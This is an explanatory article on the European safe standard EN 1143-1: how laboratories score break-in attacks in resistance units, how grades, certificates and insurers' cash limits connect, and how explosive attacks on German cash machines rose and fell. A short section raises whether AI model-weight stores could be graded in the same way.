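# European safe grades, insured cash limits and the protection of AI model weights

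## Rated safes, certificates and the insurer's limit

An insurer that covers cash or jewellery against burglary cannot watch the shop, bank branch or private house where the valuables are kept overnight. It also cannot test the safe itself, because the only sure way to learn how long a safe will hold is to break into it. Insurers in Europe therefore rely on break-ins that laboratories have already carried out. The European standard EN 1143-1 sets out how a laboratory attacks a sample safe or strongroom with tools and how it scores the attack. The score places the product in a resistance grade, from 0 to X for safes and from 0 to XIII for strongrooms. Insurers in several countries set an insured limit, the sum they will normally cover, for each of the common grades. In Britain the limit for cash left overnight is called the cash rating.

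The European text contains no sums of money. Malaysia adopted the 2012 edition as a national standard, and the Department of Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) had to add an annex of its own with British figures, as a benchmark only. Owners still have to settle the value of the contents with their insurer. (The annex gives grade 0 a limit of €9.00, so the thousands evidently went missing on the way.)

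### From the test to the plate on the door

Under EN 1143-1, a standard published by the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), a manufacturer that wants a grade sends a laboratory a sample, drawings, a specification of the materials and a list of the locks it may fit. The testing team has a leader who plans the attack, operatives who carry it out, and a timekeeper. The team studies the sample and drawings, then must choose the tools and line of attack it expects to give the lowest score. The score is based on minutes of tool work and is expressed in resistance units (RU). A minute with a noisy or smoky tool counts for more.

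Few burglars have the maker's drawings or a free choice of tools. CEN warns in the standard's introduction that a real burglary is likely to take considerably longer than a test, depending on the criminal, the site and the tools available. A grade ranks products against one another but does not predict how many minutes a burglar will need.

The laboratory's report covers only the sample that the team attacked. According to a note in the standard, the report can serve as the basis for certification but should not be treated as a certificate. The distinction matters because the customer buys a different safe from a later batch, and the maker may have changed the steel or the filling.

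A certification body deals with that gap. The European Certification Body, a company in Frankfurt, awards a mark called ECB·S, and the European Certification Body's *Certification Guideline ECB•S C10* (2025) sets out what a manufacturer has to accept in return:

- Auditors inspect the factory before the manufacturer may use the mark, and then twice a year. If they find no deficiencies, the certification body can reduce this to one visit.
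- They can arrive without notice and take products from the line or the warehouse. The certification body may also buy safes on the open market and test them against the approved design.
- The manufacturer reports any essential change to the product or its production within two weeks.
- A certificate runs for at most four years. An extension requires confirmation that the product still meets the current standard.

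A manufacturer that breaks these rules can face a caution, a contractual penalty of up to €25,000 or the loss of the certificate. The financial penalty is small compared with the value of what a few badly made safes might hold, so the main deterrent is presumably the risk of losing the certificate.

A rated safe has a metal plate on the inside face of its door that gives the maker's name or code, the standard, the resistance grade, the type of product and the year of manufacture. The European Certification Body also supplies numbered marks and records which manufacturer received which numbers. An insurer's surveyor can read the grade on the plate and look up the limit. *EN 1143-1*, a guide to the standard from the Estonian standards body EVS, counts insurers among the standard's users because they use the grades to assess risk and set requirements for cover.

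### Safes, strongrooms and cash-machine safes

In the 2012 edition, a safe is a storage unit with at least one internal side shorter than a metre, while a strongroom measures more than a metre inside in every direction. Builders can cast a strongroom in place or assemble it from prefabricated panels. The laboratory tests a set of elements that includes all the relevant joints, so it does not need a whole room.

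The resistance of a free-standing safe depends entirely on how it was manufactured, although one weighing less than a tonne must have at least one hole for anchoring. The resistance of a built-in safe, under a floor or in a wall, also depends on the material that installers put around it. The standard accounts for this by requiring the laboratory to build the test sample into concrete according to the maker's instructions. Certified Safes Ireland, a trade site with an interest in the matter, still rejects under-floor safes because, it says, no one can properly judge the concrete before or after fitting. It also says that no under-floor safe holds accredited European certification. The objection about the concrete has some force for insurers, because they see only the finished floor.

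A cash-machine safe (an "ATM safe" in the standard) is part of a larger machine and has to let banknotes through. CEN therefore allows the safe to have openings in its protective material that are forbidden in other safes, whose walls may have holes only for locks, cables and anchoring. The grades for cash-machine safes are L, the lowest, and I to VIII. Laboratories do not test the dispensing mechanism or the control unit under EN 1143-1. A companion standard, EN 1143-2, covers safes with a slot or drum for deposits.

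### The organisations and their roles

CEN's technical committee 263 (CEN/TC 263) writes and revises the standard. According to *Secure storage of cash, valuables and data media*, from the German standards body DIN, the committee also covers fire resistance and high-security locks. DIN runs a national committee that mirrors this work. BSI in Britain held the European committee's secretariat when CEN issued the 2012 edition.

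Laboratories test safes by attacking them. Nauta, a safe supplier, lists VdS in Germany, CNPP in France and Istituto Giordano in Italy among the institutes that test for the ECB·S mark. The European Certification Body then decides whether to grant the certificate, based on the laboratory's results. DAkkS, the German accreditation body, checks the certifier. The annex that DAkkS (2021) issued for the European Certification Body lists safes, cash-machine safes and strongrooms among the products it may certify. Members of the European Fire and Security Group (EFSG), a group of certifiers, recognise one another's work on safes and strongrooms. According to EFSG (2022), a common plate shows that a product has come through this arrangement.

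In Britain the Loss Prevention Certification Board (LPCB), which belongs to BRE Global, tests and certifies safes. Its standing has been disputed. Certified Safes Ireland reported in October 2016 that LPCB had been accredited as a laboratory that April but not yet as a certifier of safes. That was ten years ago, so a buyer would need to check its current accreditation.

The Association of Insurance Surveyors (AiS), also British, is closer to the insurers. Its Safe List, as Locksmith Journal's *New AiS Safe List Now Available* explains, lists makes and models with their certified grade and a recommended maximum for overnight cash, and suggests limits for hundreds of models long out of production. AiS also runs an approval scheme, but its *Certificate of Approval* (2023) for a small Burton home safe states that AiS did no testing and that the approval certifies nothing. Approval depends on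 another organisation's certificate and ends when that certificate does, in this case on 31 May 2024. The Burton model is graded S2 under EN 14450, a less demanding standard for secure cabinets. AiS approved it for commercial and domestic insurance, but according to Certified Safes Ireland, Irish insurers allow no cash cover for such cabinets.

### What a grade is worth without an accredited certificate

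Nothing stops a dealer from selling an untested box as a "grade five safe". Other sellers use wording that suggests a test without claiming one. Mike Palmer Consultancy's *How Safe Is a Safe?*, a set of slides by a British safe specialist from about 2011, collects examples such as "designed to comply with EN1143-1". A certificate alone does not prove a safe's grade either. "In principle, anyone can issue a certificate," said Falko Adomat of the European Security Systems Association (ESSA), a trade body that promotes the ECB·S mark, in SecurityInfoWatch's *Be careful when buying a safe* (2024).

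His remedy is accreditation, in which an outside authority checks whether a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. Laboratories seek it under ISO/IEC 17025 and certification bodies under ISO/IEC 17065. ESSA gains when buyers insist on accredited marks, but that does not affect the argument. An insurer that sets its limit by grade has no basis for the limit unless a competent body has confirmed the grade. The owner may discover this only after a burglary, when the insurer can reduce or refuse the claim because the information about the safe was wrong.

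Mike Palmer Consultancy's slides describe a case in which an accredited certifier apparently graded two safes too high. The certifier did not belong to EFSG. ESSA, the Swedish certifier SBSC and the manufacturers' association Eurosafe asked the laboratory SSF Testing to attack the safes, which were certified to grades III and V. SSF Testing concluded that the grade III safe deserved grade I at most, and the grade V safe grade II at most. The laboratory had worked without the makers' plans and had no chance to look for the best way to attack the safes, so it expected fuller testing to produce even lower results.

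Two safes are a very small sample, and the organisations that paid attention to this certifier were its competitors or their allies. British insurers still took the result seriously, and began to consider who had awarded a grade as well as the grade itself. Aviva told its surveyors to mark down safes from test houses outside EFSG, by two grades for safes of grade II and above and by one grade for those below. AiS suggested a cut of at least one grade and possibly two, or giving no rating. Aviva's rule would have reduced the doubtful grade V safe to grade III, still one grade above the most that SSF Testing would allow it. AiS then started its approval scheme, which accepted certificates only from LPCB's parent organisation, test houses linked to EFSG, and ECB·S.

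Owners can also invalidate a safe's certificate after buying it. Chubbsafes, a manufacturer, treats the classification of a safe under 1,000 kg as invalid until it is properly anchored, and says that an unauthorised lock change or added deposit slot invalidates the certificate. Certified Safes Ireland gives another example, the hole about 65 mm across that installers cut for a pneumatic cash tube. The plate on the door looks the same after such alterations. The European Certification Body requires its mark to be removed once third parties repair or service the safe.

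### Editions and the present revision

The first edition dates from 1997. The title of its German version, DIN's *Secure storage units* (1997), lists safes, strongroom doors and strongrooms but not cash machines. Amendment A1:2001, published in December 2002 as CEN's *Secure storage units* (2002), added cash-machine safes and their bases. A new edition followed in 2005, and CEN amended it in January 2009. CEN's *Secure storage units* (2012) added an optional gas-explosion test for cash-machine safes.

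CEN approved the current edition, *Secure storage units*, on 1 March 2019. The main addition is an optional designation, T2, for products that also withstand a test with more advanced tools. A certificate should name the edition used for grading, because a safe graded under an older one may not have undergone the newer tests.

CEN opened a periodical review of the 2019 edition in July 2024, and DIN's project entry, *Secure storage units*, gives 17 March 2026 as the start of the revision. The proposal, BSI's *NWIP for the Revision of EN 1143-1 Secure storage units*, gives four reasons for it. Burglars are using hydraulic tools more often, though these are not yet their main method. New laws have created demand for smaller safes. EN 17646 now covers locks with a network connection, but EN 1143-1 does not yet refer to it. Manufacturers also sell safes on plinths, and the rules for anchoring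 such safes differ between countries and laboratories.

DIN's *Secure storage units* (2026), published on 31 July 2026, contains the German and English versions of prEN 1143-1:2026, the draft of the European standard EN 1143-1. The test for a safe on a base is in a new clause, 8.2, which covers the anchoring of free-standing safes with a plinth. Another new clause introduces a hydraulic test, and products that pass it are marked HYD.

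As of early October 2026, the draft is open for public comment. The Lithuanian standards body lists the enquiry on CEN's *Secure storage units* (2026) as running from 14 August to 18 October, while DIN accepts comments until 29 October. A formal vote follows, so the new tests could still change, and the 2019 edition stays in force for now.

### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A weight store is any system that holds a usable copy, from backup storage to the servers that run the model. Its owner faces a problem similar to that of someone who keeps cash in a safe. The question is whether an insurer or a regulator could limit the value at risk in a weight store according to a tested grade, as insurers do for safes.

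## How the European test scores a break-in

EN 1143-1 calls the score of a single attack the resistance value. To calculate it, the laboratory multiplies the minutes of tool work by a coefficient and adds a fixed number for each tool.

The 2012 edition, which the Department of Standards Malaysia reprinted in full, describes the method in detail. The current edition appears to score attacks the same way. CEN's 2019 edition has the same grade values for safes, and its list of changes does not mention the clause that contains the formula. The list includes three additions to the main annex of attack tools: a power supply, a plug and a cable connector.

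### Preparing the attack

A laboratory attacks only some of the sizes in a manufacturer's range of safes, so one set of attacks can support the grade of several models. Under the 2018 type-test guide of the European Certification Body (ECB), the laboratory chooses the samples, alone or with ECB, and should take no more than it needs to assess the whole range. The samples must arrive at least two weeks before the test, and the laboratory checks them against the manufacturer's documents.

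These documents contain most of what a burglar would otherwise have to guess. The drawings show cross-sections, joints, existing holes, the position of the locks and bolts, and any area with extra protection. They also show the relocking devices, which hold the bolts in place if someone attacks the door. An ordinary customer never sees much of this, because the standard requires a cover plate inside the door that hides the locks and bolts even when the door is open.

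The team may make exploratory attacks before it settles on a plan, but these do not count towards the number of attacks that the standard requires. The team may not make a scored attack where earlier work has weakened the sample. It may use holes that the manufacturer left in the product, except the anchoring holes in the base of a safe.

The test team attacks a free-standing safe at least twice, once for partial access and once for complete access. It attacks a strongroom with a door at least once on the wall and once on the door, both times for complete access. CEN sets no value for partial access to a strongroom, presumably because a burglar with one arm through the wall can reach very little. If some part of the product has a different construction and may be weaker, the team must also attack that part.

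### When an attack succeeds

The team has gained access when a rigid test block passes through the opening. For partial access, the team can use any of three blocks, each 150 mm long: a circular one 125 mm across, a square one with sides of 112 mm or a rectangular one of 100 by 125 mm. Each has a cross-section of about 125 cm², roughly the size of a hole that lets a hand through.

The blocks for complete access are 400 mm long and have almost eight times the cross-section of those for partial access. The round one is 350 mm across. The team can also gain complete access by removing the door, or by opening it far enough to leave a gap of at least 300 mm along at least four-fifths of the interior's height. Pulling a built-in safe out of its concrete also counts as complete access.

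The team stops an attack once it can reasonably expect to learn nothing more about the grade, for instance because the score has already passed that of an earlier attack. An attack left unfinished for this reason still counts as one of the required tests.

CEN also restricts how the team works:

- Only the leader and two operatives may work on the sample in any one attack, and no more than two people at a time.
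- They may not use two powered tools at once, or combine a powered tool with a thermal or hammering tool.
- They may not alter a tool or remove its safety devices. Specially made tools form a separate group, and even the smallest adds 18 RU to the score, whereas many small hand tools add nothing.
- They may not gain leverage from the way the laboratory has set up the sample, for example by working under a safe that stands on supports.

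### What the timekeeper counts

The timekeeper starts the clock when a tool touches the sample and stops it when the tool leaves. Everyone present must be able to see the clock, and a sound or light signal marks the beginning and end of each period. The operating time is the total of these periods.

Operating time includes minutes in which a tool makes no visible mark. It also includes the time operatives need to position a tool inside the sample, free a stuck tool or turn the sample over. The clock keeps running if they have to lift a tool briefly to change its angle.

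The clock stops while the team leader inspects the sample, while operatives clear debris or move a tool stand, and when the leader interrupts the attack for safety. A safe that fills the room with smoke therefore gains no RU while the air clears, although the smoke might well drive off a burglar. Assembling the tools for the first time does not count either, because the basic values already cover it. As a result, an attack with twenty minutes of operating time can take far longer from start to finish.

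For two-handed hammering, the timekeeper counts the blows and converts them into minutes, presumably because operatives differ in strength and pace. A blow counts as one second for a light hammer that strikes the sample directly, and as four seconds for a heavier one that strikes through an accessory. The team may strike at most 250 blows in one attack. At four seconds each, 250 blows count as 16 minutes and 40 seconds, or 125 RU at the coefficient for the heavier hammer.

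### The formula

For each attack, the laboratory calculates:

resistance value = (total operating time × highest tool coefficient used) + sum of basic values

The time is in minutes. The laboratory rounds the result up to the next whole number, so an attack that comes to 119.2 RU scores 120.

CEN sorts the tools into five categories, mainly by size, weight and power. Small hand tools are in category A, and longer or heavier versions are in category B. Category S contains machines that draw up to 11,000 watts, which laboratories may use only on strongrooms and strongroom doors.

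| Tool category | Coefficient (RU per minute) | Working time for 1 RU | Products attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 12 seconds | Safes and strongrooms |
| B | 7.5 | 8 seconds | Safes and strongrooms |
| C | 10 | 6 seconds | Safes and strongrooms |
| D | 15 | 4 seconds | Safes and strongrooms |
| S | 35 | 1.7 seconds | Strongrooms only |

One RU is defined as one minute's use of a tool with coefficient 1 and basic value 0. The lowest coefficient on the tool list is 5, so using even the lightest tools adds 1 RU every 12 seconds. If a team substitutes one tool for another, the higher of the two coefficients applies, so using a light tool for a heavy tool's job does not lower the coefficient.

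Basic values range from 0 for many small hand tools to 300 for the largest machine in category S. Attachments and parts that wear out have their own basic values, from 1 to 140 RU. Lamps, measuring equipment and similar aids add only a basic value, and their use is not timed.

The 2012 edition lists some hydraulic equipment among these aids. The team adds RU each time it applies pressure, but none for the minutes this takes. That looks like a weakness now that burglars use hydraulic tools more often, as BSI notes in its proposal for the current revision.

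### Exposure and trouble, not delay

CEN's resistance value accounts for more than the minutes a break-in takes and the strength of the tools. The coefficient represents noise, smoke, fumes and other effects that make the burglary more likely to be detected. The basic value represents the difficulty of obtaining a tool, carrying it to the site and using it there, including the knowledge and experience required. In the 2019 edition, CEN added the conditions that a tool depends on, such as water cooling and a power supply.

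On these definitions, a minute with a category D tool scores three times as much as a minute with a category A tool because it exposes the burglar to three times the risk, regardless of its effect on the steel. The resistance value therefore measures the attacker's exposure and trouble, not how long the safe will delay an attacker. American ratings, by contrast, are times in minutes.

In practice, exposure and speed are hard to separate, since a more powerful tool is often both louder and faster. CEN's committee tried to account for this in its February 2017 draft by updating the list of tools, which had not changed since the standard's first edition, and redefining the coefficient to represent a tool's efficiency as well as the risk of detection. The committee also warned that products tested under the older editions would usually be less secure than those tested under the new one.

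The committee did not apply this to all products. In the edition that CEN approved in 2019, the main list of tools still uses the old definition, and the definition that includes efficiency applies only to a separate list for the optional T2 test. A product has to reach the same grade values with those newer tools to earn the T2 mark. The grade of a safe without the mark is still based largely on a list of tools from 1997, even if its certificate is from last year.

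### From a score to a grade

A product has to reach the following minimum values. The values for safes are the same in the 2012 and 2019 editions. The values for strongrooms come from the 2012 edition, and the committee left them unchanged in its 2017 draft.

| Resistance grade | Partial access, safes (RU) | Complete access, safes and strongrooms (RU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| I | 30 | 50 |
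| II | 50 | 80 |
| III | 80 | 120 |
| IV | 120 | 180 |
| V | 180 | 270 |
| VI | 270 | 400 |
| VII | 400 | 600 |
| VIII | 550 | 825 |
| IX | 700 | 1,050 |
| X | 900 | 1,350 |
| XI | strongrooms only | 2,000 |
| XII | strongrooms only | 3,000 |
| XIII | strongrooms only | 4,500 |

A safe must reach both values for its grade, and the lowest score of each kind is the one that counts. Suppose the lowest scores are 130 RU for making a hand-sized hole and 170 RU for gaining complete access. The first is high enough for grade IV, but the second is 10 RU short, so the safe can only be grade III.

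Between grades I and VII, the score for complete access rises by roughly half with each grade. A grade VI safe has therefore withstood more than three times the score of a grade III safe, although its grade number is only twice as high. Above grade VII the percentage increases are smaller, but they grow again for the three grades that only strongrooms can reach.

To earn a grade, a safe needs suitable locks as well as a high enough score. EN 1300, the European standard for high-security locks, divides them into classes, of which A is the lowest. Safes up to grade II need one class A lock, and grade III safes need one class B lock. Grades IV and V need two class B locks, and grades VI and above need two class C locks, except that a grade XIII strongroom door needs two class D locks.

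Free-standing safes that weigh less than 1,000 kg must also withstand an attempt to tear them from their anchoring. The required force is 50 kN up to grade III and 100 kN, about the weight of ten tonnes, from grade IV.

For cash-machine safes, CEN allows a lower score when the team enlarges a banknote opening. The value for partial access falls from 80 to 65 RU at grade III and from 180 to 145 RU at grade V. The team also attacks the fixings that hold the safe to the floor. These must withstand 50 RU at grades II to V and 160 RU at grade VIII.

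Under the 2012 edition, the laboratory did not attack the body of a safe in grade L, the lowest cash-machine grade, if the steel was thick and strong enough and the welds met a set standard. CEN deleted these construction rules in 2019.

### The minutes behind a score

The same score can result from attacks of very different lengths. All the examples that follow are illustrative and do not describe real tests. Each of these three attacks scores exactly 120 RU, the minimum for complete access to a grade III safe:

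| Operating time | Highest coefficient | Sum of basic values | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 minutes | 5 | 5 | 23 × 5 + 5 = 120 |
| 8 minutes | 10 | 40 | 8 × 10 + 40 = 120 |
| 4 minutes | 15 | 60 | 4 × 15 + 60 = 120 |

An insurer that knows only the grade cannot tell which of these attacks the safe withstood. The difference matters if a guard needs ten minutes to arrive. The laboratory records the tools and every period of operating time, but the plate on the door gives only the grade.

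The team looks for the attack with the lowest score in RU, which may not be the fastest. If an attack with heavier tools opened the same safe in three minutes but scored 130 RU, the 23-minute attack at 120 RU would still determine the grade.

When a team uses several tools, the highest coefficient applies to all the minutes, including those spent with lighter tools. Suppose a team works for ten minutes with a tool of coefficient 5, then for two minutes with a tool of coefficient 15, and the basic values total 65. The score is 12 × 15 + 65, or 245 RU. If the laboratory weighted each tool separately, the score would be 50 + 30 + 65, or 145 RU. For complete access, 245 RU is enough for grade IV, but 145 RU is only enough for grade III.

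This rule penalizes changing to a heavier tool late in an attack. In the example, the change adds 100 RU for the ten minutes already worked. If the heavier tool accounts for 60 of the 65 RU in basic values, changing lowers the team's score only if the light tool would need more than 38 further minutes. A burglar would change tools to save far less time than that. The rule also weakens the link between the score and the risk of detection, because it adds those 100 RU for minutes when the team was working quietly.

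Strongrooms have much higher values at the top of the scale, but they also face stronger tools. With a category S machine and its attachments, the coefficient is 35 and the basic values might come to 315. At that rate:

- Grade VIII, at 825 RU, represents about 15 minutes of operating time.
- Grade XIII, at 4,500 RU, represents about two hours.

The basic values of such machines are so high that a team looking for the lowest score has no reason to use them lower down the scale. A strongroom needs 270 RU for grade V, and a team that brought this equipment would have 315 RU before it started work, so the attack could never show that the strongroom falls short of the grade. A grade V plate therefore doesn't indicate how quickly a heavy machine would get through the wall.

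Safes and strongrooms of the same grade are also tested with different tools. At grade X, both require 1,350 RU for complete access. A team attacking the safe is limited to tools with a coefficient of 15 or less, and with basic values of 60 it would need 86 minutes to reach that score. The category S equipment described above, used on the strongroom, would reach it in just under half an hour.

### What the test leaves out

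The team has to get in by force and may not pick or manipulate the locks. EN 1300 deals with how well a lock resists those quieter methods. A resistance grade therefore doesn't cover entry by someone who has the code or a copy of the key. Owners sometimes keep the key in the same building, which increases this risk.

Time locks and time-delay locks do not add to the score. A time lock keeps the door shut until a set hour, and a time-delay lock makes anyone with the code wait before the door opens. Both could delay an attack, so the laboratory removes or disables them. The sample must also include any optional feature that might weaken the safe. The score should therefore describe the product in its weakest approved form, and an owner who fits a time lock has more protection than the grade indicates.

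A free-standing safe does not have to be anchored while the team tries to gain access. To make a hand-sized hole, the team may tip the safe over to reach another side, and the time this takes counts as operating time. Separate, optional tests cover explosives, gas and core drills.

The score also leaves out alarms, even though the coefficients are supposed to reflect the risk of detection. From grade III upwards, a safe must have a cable hole or some other provision for connecting an alarm, but the test does not cover whether anyone will connect one or respond to it. In an isolated building with no alarm, a burglar can make a lot of noise at little risk, so the same number of RU represents less protection.

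CEN warns that real burglaries are likely to take longer than tests, but it gives no factor for converting test times into real ones. The minutes in the examples above are best read as the time a well-prepared team would need under laboratory rules.

### Would another laboratory reach the same score?

CEN's introduction to the standard says that the results, and how well a laboratory can repeat them, depend on the testing team's skill. In 2012 CEN added that machine tests were under development. The 2019 edition contains the same sentence, so after seven years the committee still had no machine test ready to adopt. The standard recommends that laboratories hold accreditation and take part in joint tests to keep their results consistent.

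Small differences in the testers' skill can change a safe's grade. Suppose two teams attack identical safes with the same tools, at coefficient 15 and with basic values of 60. One team gains complete access after eight minutes, so its safe scores 180 RU, just enough for grade IV. The other takes seven and a half minutes, so its safe scores 173 RU and is grade III. The choice of laboratory can therefore matter to a manufacturer that designs a safe to pass a threshold by a narrow margin.

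There is some evidence of much larger gaps. In the case described earlier, SSF Testing concluded that a safe with a grade V certificate deserved grade II at most. Grade V requires 180 RU for partial access and 270 for complete access. A safe that fails to reach grade III has scored less than 80 for partial access or less than 120 for complete access, so on at least one measure this safe achieved less than half the score its certificate implied. VdS (2010), the German test house, also reported follow-up tests that cast doubt on the value of certain certificates. Its first example was a grade V safe, possibly the same one.

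Results like these do not show how much two competent teams would normally differ, because the original laboratory may have made mistakes or the manufacturer may have sold safes weaker than the sample. Measuring that difference requires several laboratories to attack identical samples.

The SECOTA project set out to do this in 2019. According to a&s Adria's *Rigorous SECOTA test for the security of safes*, test institutes from six countries were to attack 126 specially made specimens that March and April. Each institute received an identical set of 16 and was to carry out 35 tests under independent supervision. Six sets make 96, so the other 30 specimens were presumably spares or meant for laboratories that joined later. The specimens ranged from plain metal sheets to layered constructions and high-strength armour. Falko Adomat of ESSA, the project's manager, called it the largest independent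 comparison so far under EN 1143-1.

The organisers seem to have known about the rivalry between certifiers. Under the rules in ECB's *Comparability of Testing and Certification in Europe* (2018), any laboratory could take part, whichever group it belonged to, and established laboratories were not to judge unknown ones. The comparison was meant to cover more than one tool and to reveal differences in how laboratories interpret the standard and approach a test.

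Standard specimens are a good way to check whether two teams cut through the same material at the same speed, but probably a less good way to check whether both would find the weakest point of a complete safe. Finding that point is the part of the test that depends most on judgement. A laboratory could do well on the specimens and still grade a safe too high because it overlooked a poor joint.

The working group planned to discuss the results internally in May 2019, and the laboratories would then announce that they had taken part. Neither ESSA nor ECB appears to have published figures on how far the scores differed. ECB says that every test body it recognises goes through the comparison, but an insurer still does not know whether two laboratories typically differ by 5 RU or by a whole grade.

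## Extra tests for explosives, gas and core drills

The tool test for a resistance grade does not cover explosions, although gangs in Germany have been blowing up cash machines for more than a decade. EN 1143-1 has separate tests for explosives and some other attacks, and a safe that passes one gets a mark after its grade. The marks are EX for solid explosives, GAS for explosive gas, CD for core drills (which cut out a cylinder of material) and T2 for newer versions of ordinary burglary tools. These tests are optional, so a safe can have a high grade without any of the marks.

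### How attacks on cash machines changed

Germany had twelve explosions at cash machines in 2011, according to schadenprisma (2025), a German insurers' journal. By 2015 the number of successful attacks alone was more than five times as high. Friedrich Schneider, a risk adviser at the insurer R+V, said in a Reuters report (Lauer 2026, in *R+V*) that thieves mainly used gas until 2019. Attacks with solid explosives then rose sharply. By 2023 they made up 87% of explosions, according to *Angriffe auf Geldautomaten*, the annual report of Germany's federal criminal police, the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA).

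The thieves also succeeded more often, getting the cash in about 60% of their attacks in 2022, compared with fewer than half until 2021. Explosives may not be the only reason, since schadenprisma also describes the gangs as more professional. A machine installed in 2015 still had the same grade on its plate in 2022, but an attack on it was more likely to succeed.

The 2022 total in the table is police data from a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *The great cash crash* (2025), and the number of successful attacks that year is from schadenprisma. The 2023 figures are from the BKA report. The 2024 figures are from the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question, Deutscher Bundestag's *Sprengung von Geldautomaten in den Jahren von 2005 bis 2025* (2026).

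| Year | Explosions, including attempts | Cash taken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 496 | 298 | 60% |
| 2023 | 461 | 276 | 60% |
| 2024 | 269 | 144 | 54% |

Thieves took €28.4 million in 2023 and about €13.4 million in 2024, or roughly €103,000 and €93,000 per successful theft. Losses fell mainly because there were fewer successful thefts.

The BKA plans to publish its final figures for 2025 in the second half of 2026. Police had recorded 115 attacks by November 2025, Cyprus Mail reported. R+V, which insures about a quarter of Germany's cash machines, counted almost 70% fewer cases in 2025 than in 2023, and about 60% fewer in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

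The stolen cash is often the smaller part of the loss. Many German cash machines stand directly beneath flats, and an explosion can bring down parts of walls and endanger the residents. Reuters put the total damage since 2020 at more than €400 million. In 2024, thieves in the south-western state of Baden-Württemberg stole €1.8 million and caused an estimated €5.7 million of property damage, according to a paper of the state parliament (Landtag). An insured limit for the contents of a safe does not cover that property damage.

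### What EX and GAS promise

For either the EX (explosives) or GAS mark, the laboratory sets off an explosion and then attacks the damaged unit with tools. The unit must still reach a minimum score for partial access. Safes, cash-machine safes and strongrooms can earn EX from grade II upwards. GAS is only for cash-machine safes of grades II to VIII. *Are you a manufacturer of safes?*, from the French certifier CNPP, explains that the gas test examines how the walls and door withstand the pressure and whether the safe stays shut.

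The score required after the blast is about 5% of the grade's normal value for complete access. The values below for safes come from CEN's 2019 edition, and the strongroom value comes from the 2012 edition, which the Department of Standards Malaysia reprinted. The times are converted using two of the ordinary tool coefficients and leave out basic values. Including basic values would make the times shorter.

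| Grade | Normal value, complete access (RU) | Required after the blast, partial access (RU) | Time at coefficient 5 | Time at coefficient 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | 80 | 4 | 48 seconds | 16 seconds |
| III | 120 | 6 | 1 min 12 s | 24 seconds |
| V | 270 | 14 | 2 min 48 s | 56 seconds |
| VIII | 825 | 41 | 8 min 12 s | 2 min 44 s |
| X | 1,350 | 68 | 13 min 36 s | 4 min 32 s |
| XIII (strongroom) | 4,500 | 225 | 45 minutes | 15 minutes |

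At the common grades, the EX mark means little more than that the test explosion alone will not make a hole big enough for a hand. Making the same hole in an undamaged grade III safe takes 80 RU, but the safe can lose more than nine-tenths of that resistance in the blast and still qualify for the mark. The mark does not cover explosions more powerful than the one used in the laboratory.

Such a low requirement is defensible because an explosion wakes the neighbourhood, leaving the burglar little time to work with a tool. Even one more minute of work may make him give up.

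The German gangs, however, seem to have planned for the noise. They prefer to escape in high-powered cars, according to Polizei Recklinghausen's *Number of ATM break-ins declining*, a police page from North Rhine-Westphalia. In Öffentliche Sicherheit's *Schlag gegen Bankomatsprenger* (2026), an article in the Austrian interior ministry's magazine, an investigator describes gangs that test their cars on racetracks. Some also attend training sites in the Netherlands to practise on different types of cash machine. This preparation makes them more like the laboratory team. It also weakens the assumption behind the tool coefficients that noise is a disadvantage to the attacker, because noise matters little to a gang that expects to leave before the police arrive.

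CEN tightened the EX test in 2012. Until then, the score after the blast was for complete access, but thieves can empty much of a cash machine through a smaller hole. The revised test uses the score for partial access, which is stricter provided the required number of RU stayed the same.

### Core drills

The CD mark has a far higher threshold. To earn it, safes of grades IV to X must all reach 1,000 RU for partial access in the core-drill test. For strongrooms of grades VIII to XIII, the figure is 10,000 RU. CEN does not offer the mark for lower grades or for cash-machine safes.

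The CD threshold does not rise with the grade, so the mark adds most to the lower grades. A grade IV safe needs 120 RU for partial access in the ordinary tool test, and CD requires more than eight times as much. A grade X safe already needs 900 RU. For strongrooms, 10,000 RU is twelve times the complete access value for grade VIII and more than twice that for grade XIII.

The core-drill test has its own equipment and scoring clause, so any conversion into minutes is rough. At a coefficient of 35, the highest on the ordinary tool list, 1,000 RU would take about 29 minutes and 10,000 RU about four and three-quarter hours, again without basic values. A grade III safe with EX may resist attack for about a minute after the blast. The core-drill and EX marks each appear on the plate as a couple of letters, and a customer could easily assume they add equal protection.

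### Newer tools and the T2 mark

The T2 mark shows that a product reaches its grade's ordinary values when tested against a newer list of tools. It addresses burglars who use the same method with better equipment. Safes and strongrooms of every grade are eligible. A T2 product that also has an EX, GAS or CD mark must reach the scores for that mark under the T2 rules too.

Mark Brookes, in *T2 certification*, an article for the safe maker Chubbsafes, describes the main differences:

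- Electric disc cutters on the new list have 1,350 watts, up from 800, and thinner, more abrasive discs.
- The list includes carbide-tipped hole cutters and tungsten-tipped circular saws, which anyone can buy in a DIY shop.
- It allows more types of thermal lance, and electric building hammers for the highest levels of protection.

Before the revision, the committee's side asked independent laboratories to try the newer tools on existing products. According to Brookes, some high-grade models did so badly that their recommended level would have dropped by up to two grades, for instance from V to III. On at least one measure, that drop would have cut the score implied by the safe's grade by more than a third.

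The individual results are confidential, and Chubbsafes sells T2 safes. Brookes writes that there is no evidence that burglars are already defeating certified products. ESSA, which he quotes, limits the two-grade drop to some higher-graded products. An insurer therefore cannot mark down every older safe by two grades on this evidence, but it has no public figures for calculating a fairer reduction.

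T2 did not change the grade of any safe already sold, but Nauta's *Burglar resistance standard EN 1143-1 extended* suggests that insurers may set higher requirements where the risk is high.

### Why the German attacks fell

Banks made many security changes while the number of explosions was falling. Lauer reports that R+V credits the decline to dye systems that stain banknotes, fog machines and reinforced-concrete housings. In Hesse, banks formed an alliance in 2022 to promote such measures, along with video surveillance and locking cash machines away at night. Banks in North Rhine-Westphalia fitted cartridges that dye the notes and glue them together. Auster (2026) reports in *Weniger Geldautomaten in NRW gesprengt* that banks there also removed machines from places that suited the gangs, such as those near a motorway.

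Attacks in North Rhine-Westphalia between the start of the year and 8 May fell from 76 in 2022 to 54 in 2023, 16 in 2024, 13 in 2025 and nine in 2026. Explosions in Hesse fell from 61 in 2023 to six in 2025. WNOZ's *Geldautomatensprenger gehen 2026 in Hessen bislang leer aus* (2026) reports another six in Hesse in the part of 2026 it covers, and the thieves got nothing from any of them.

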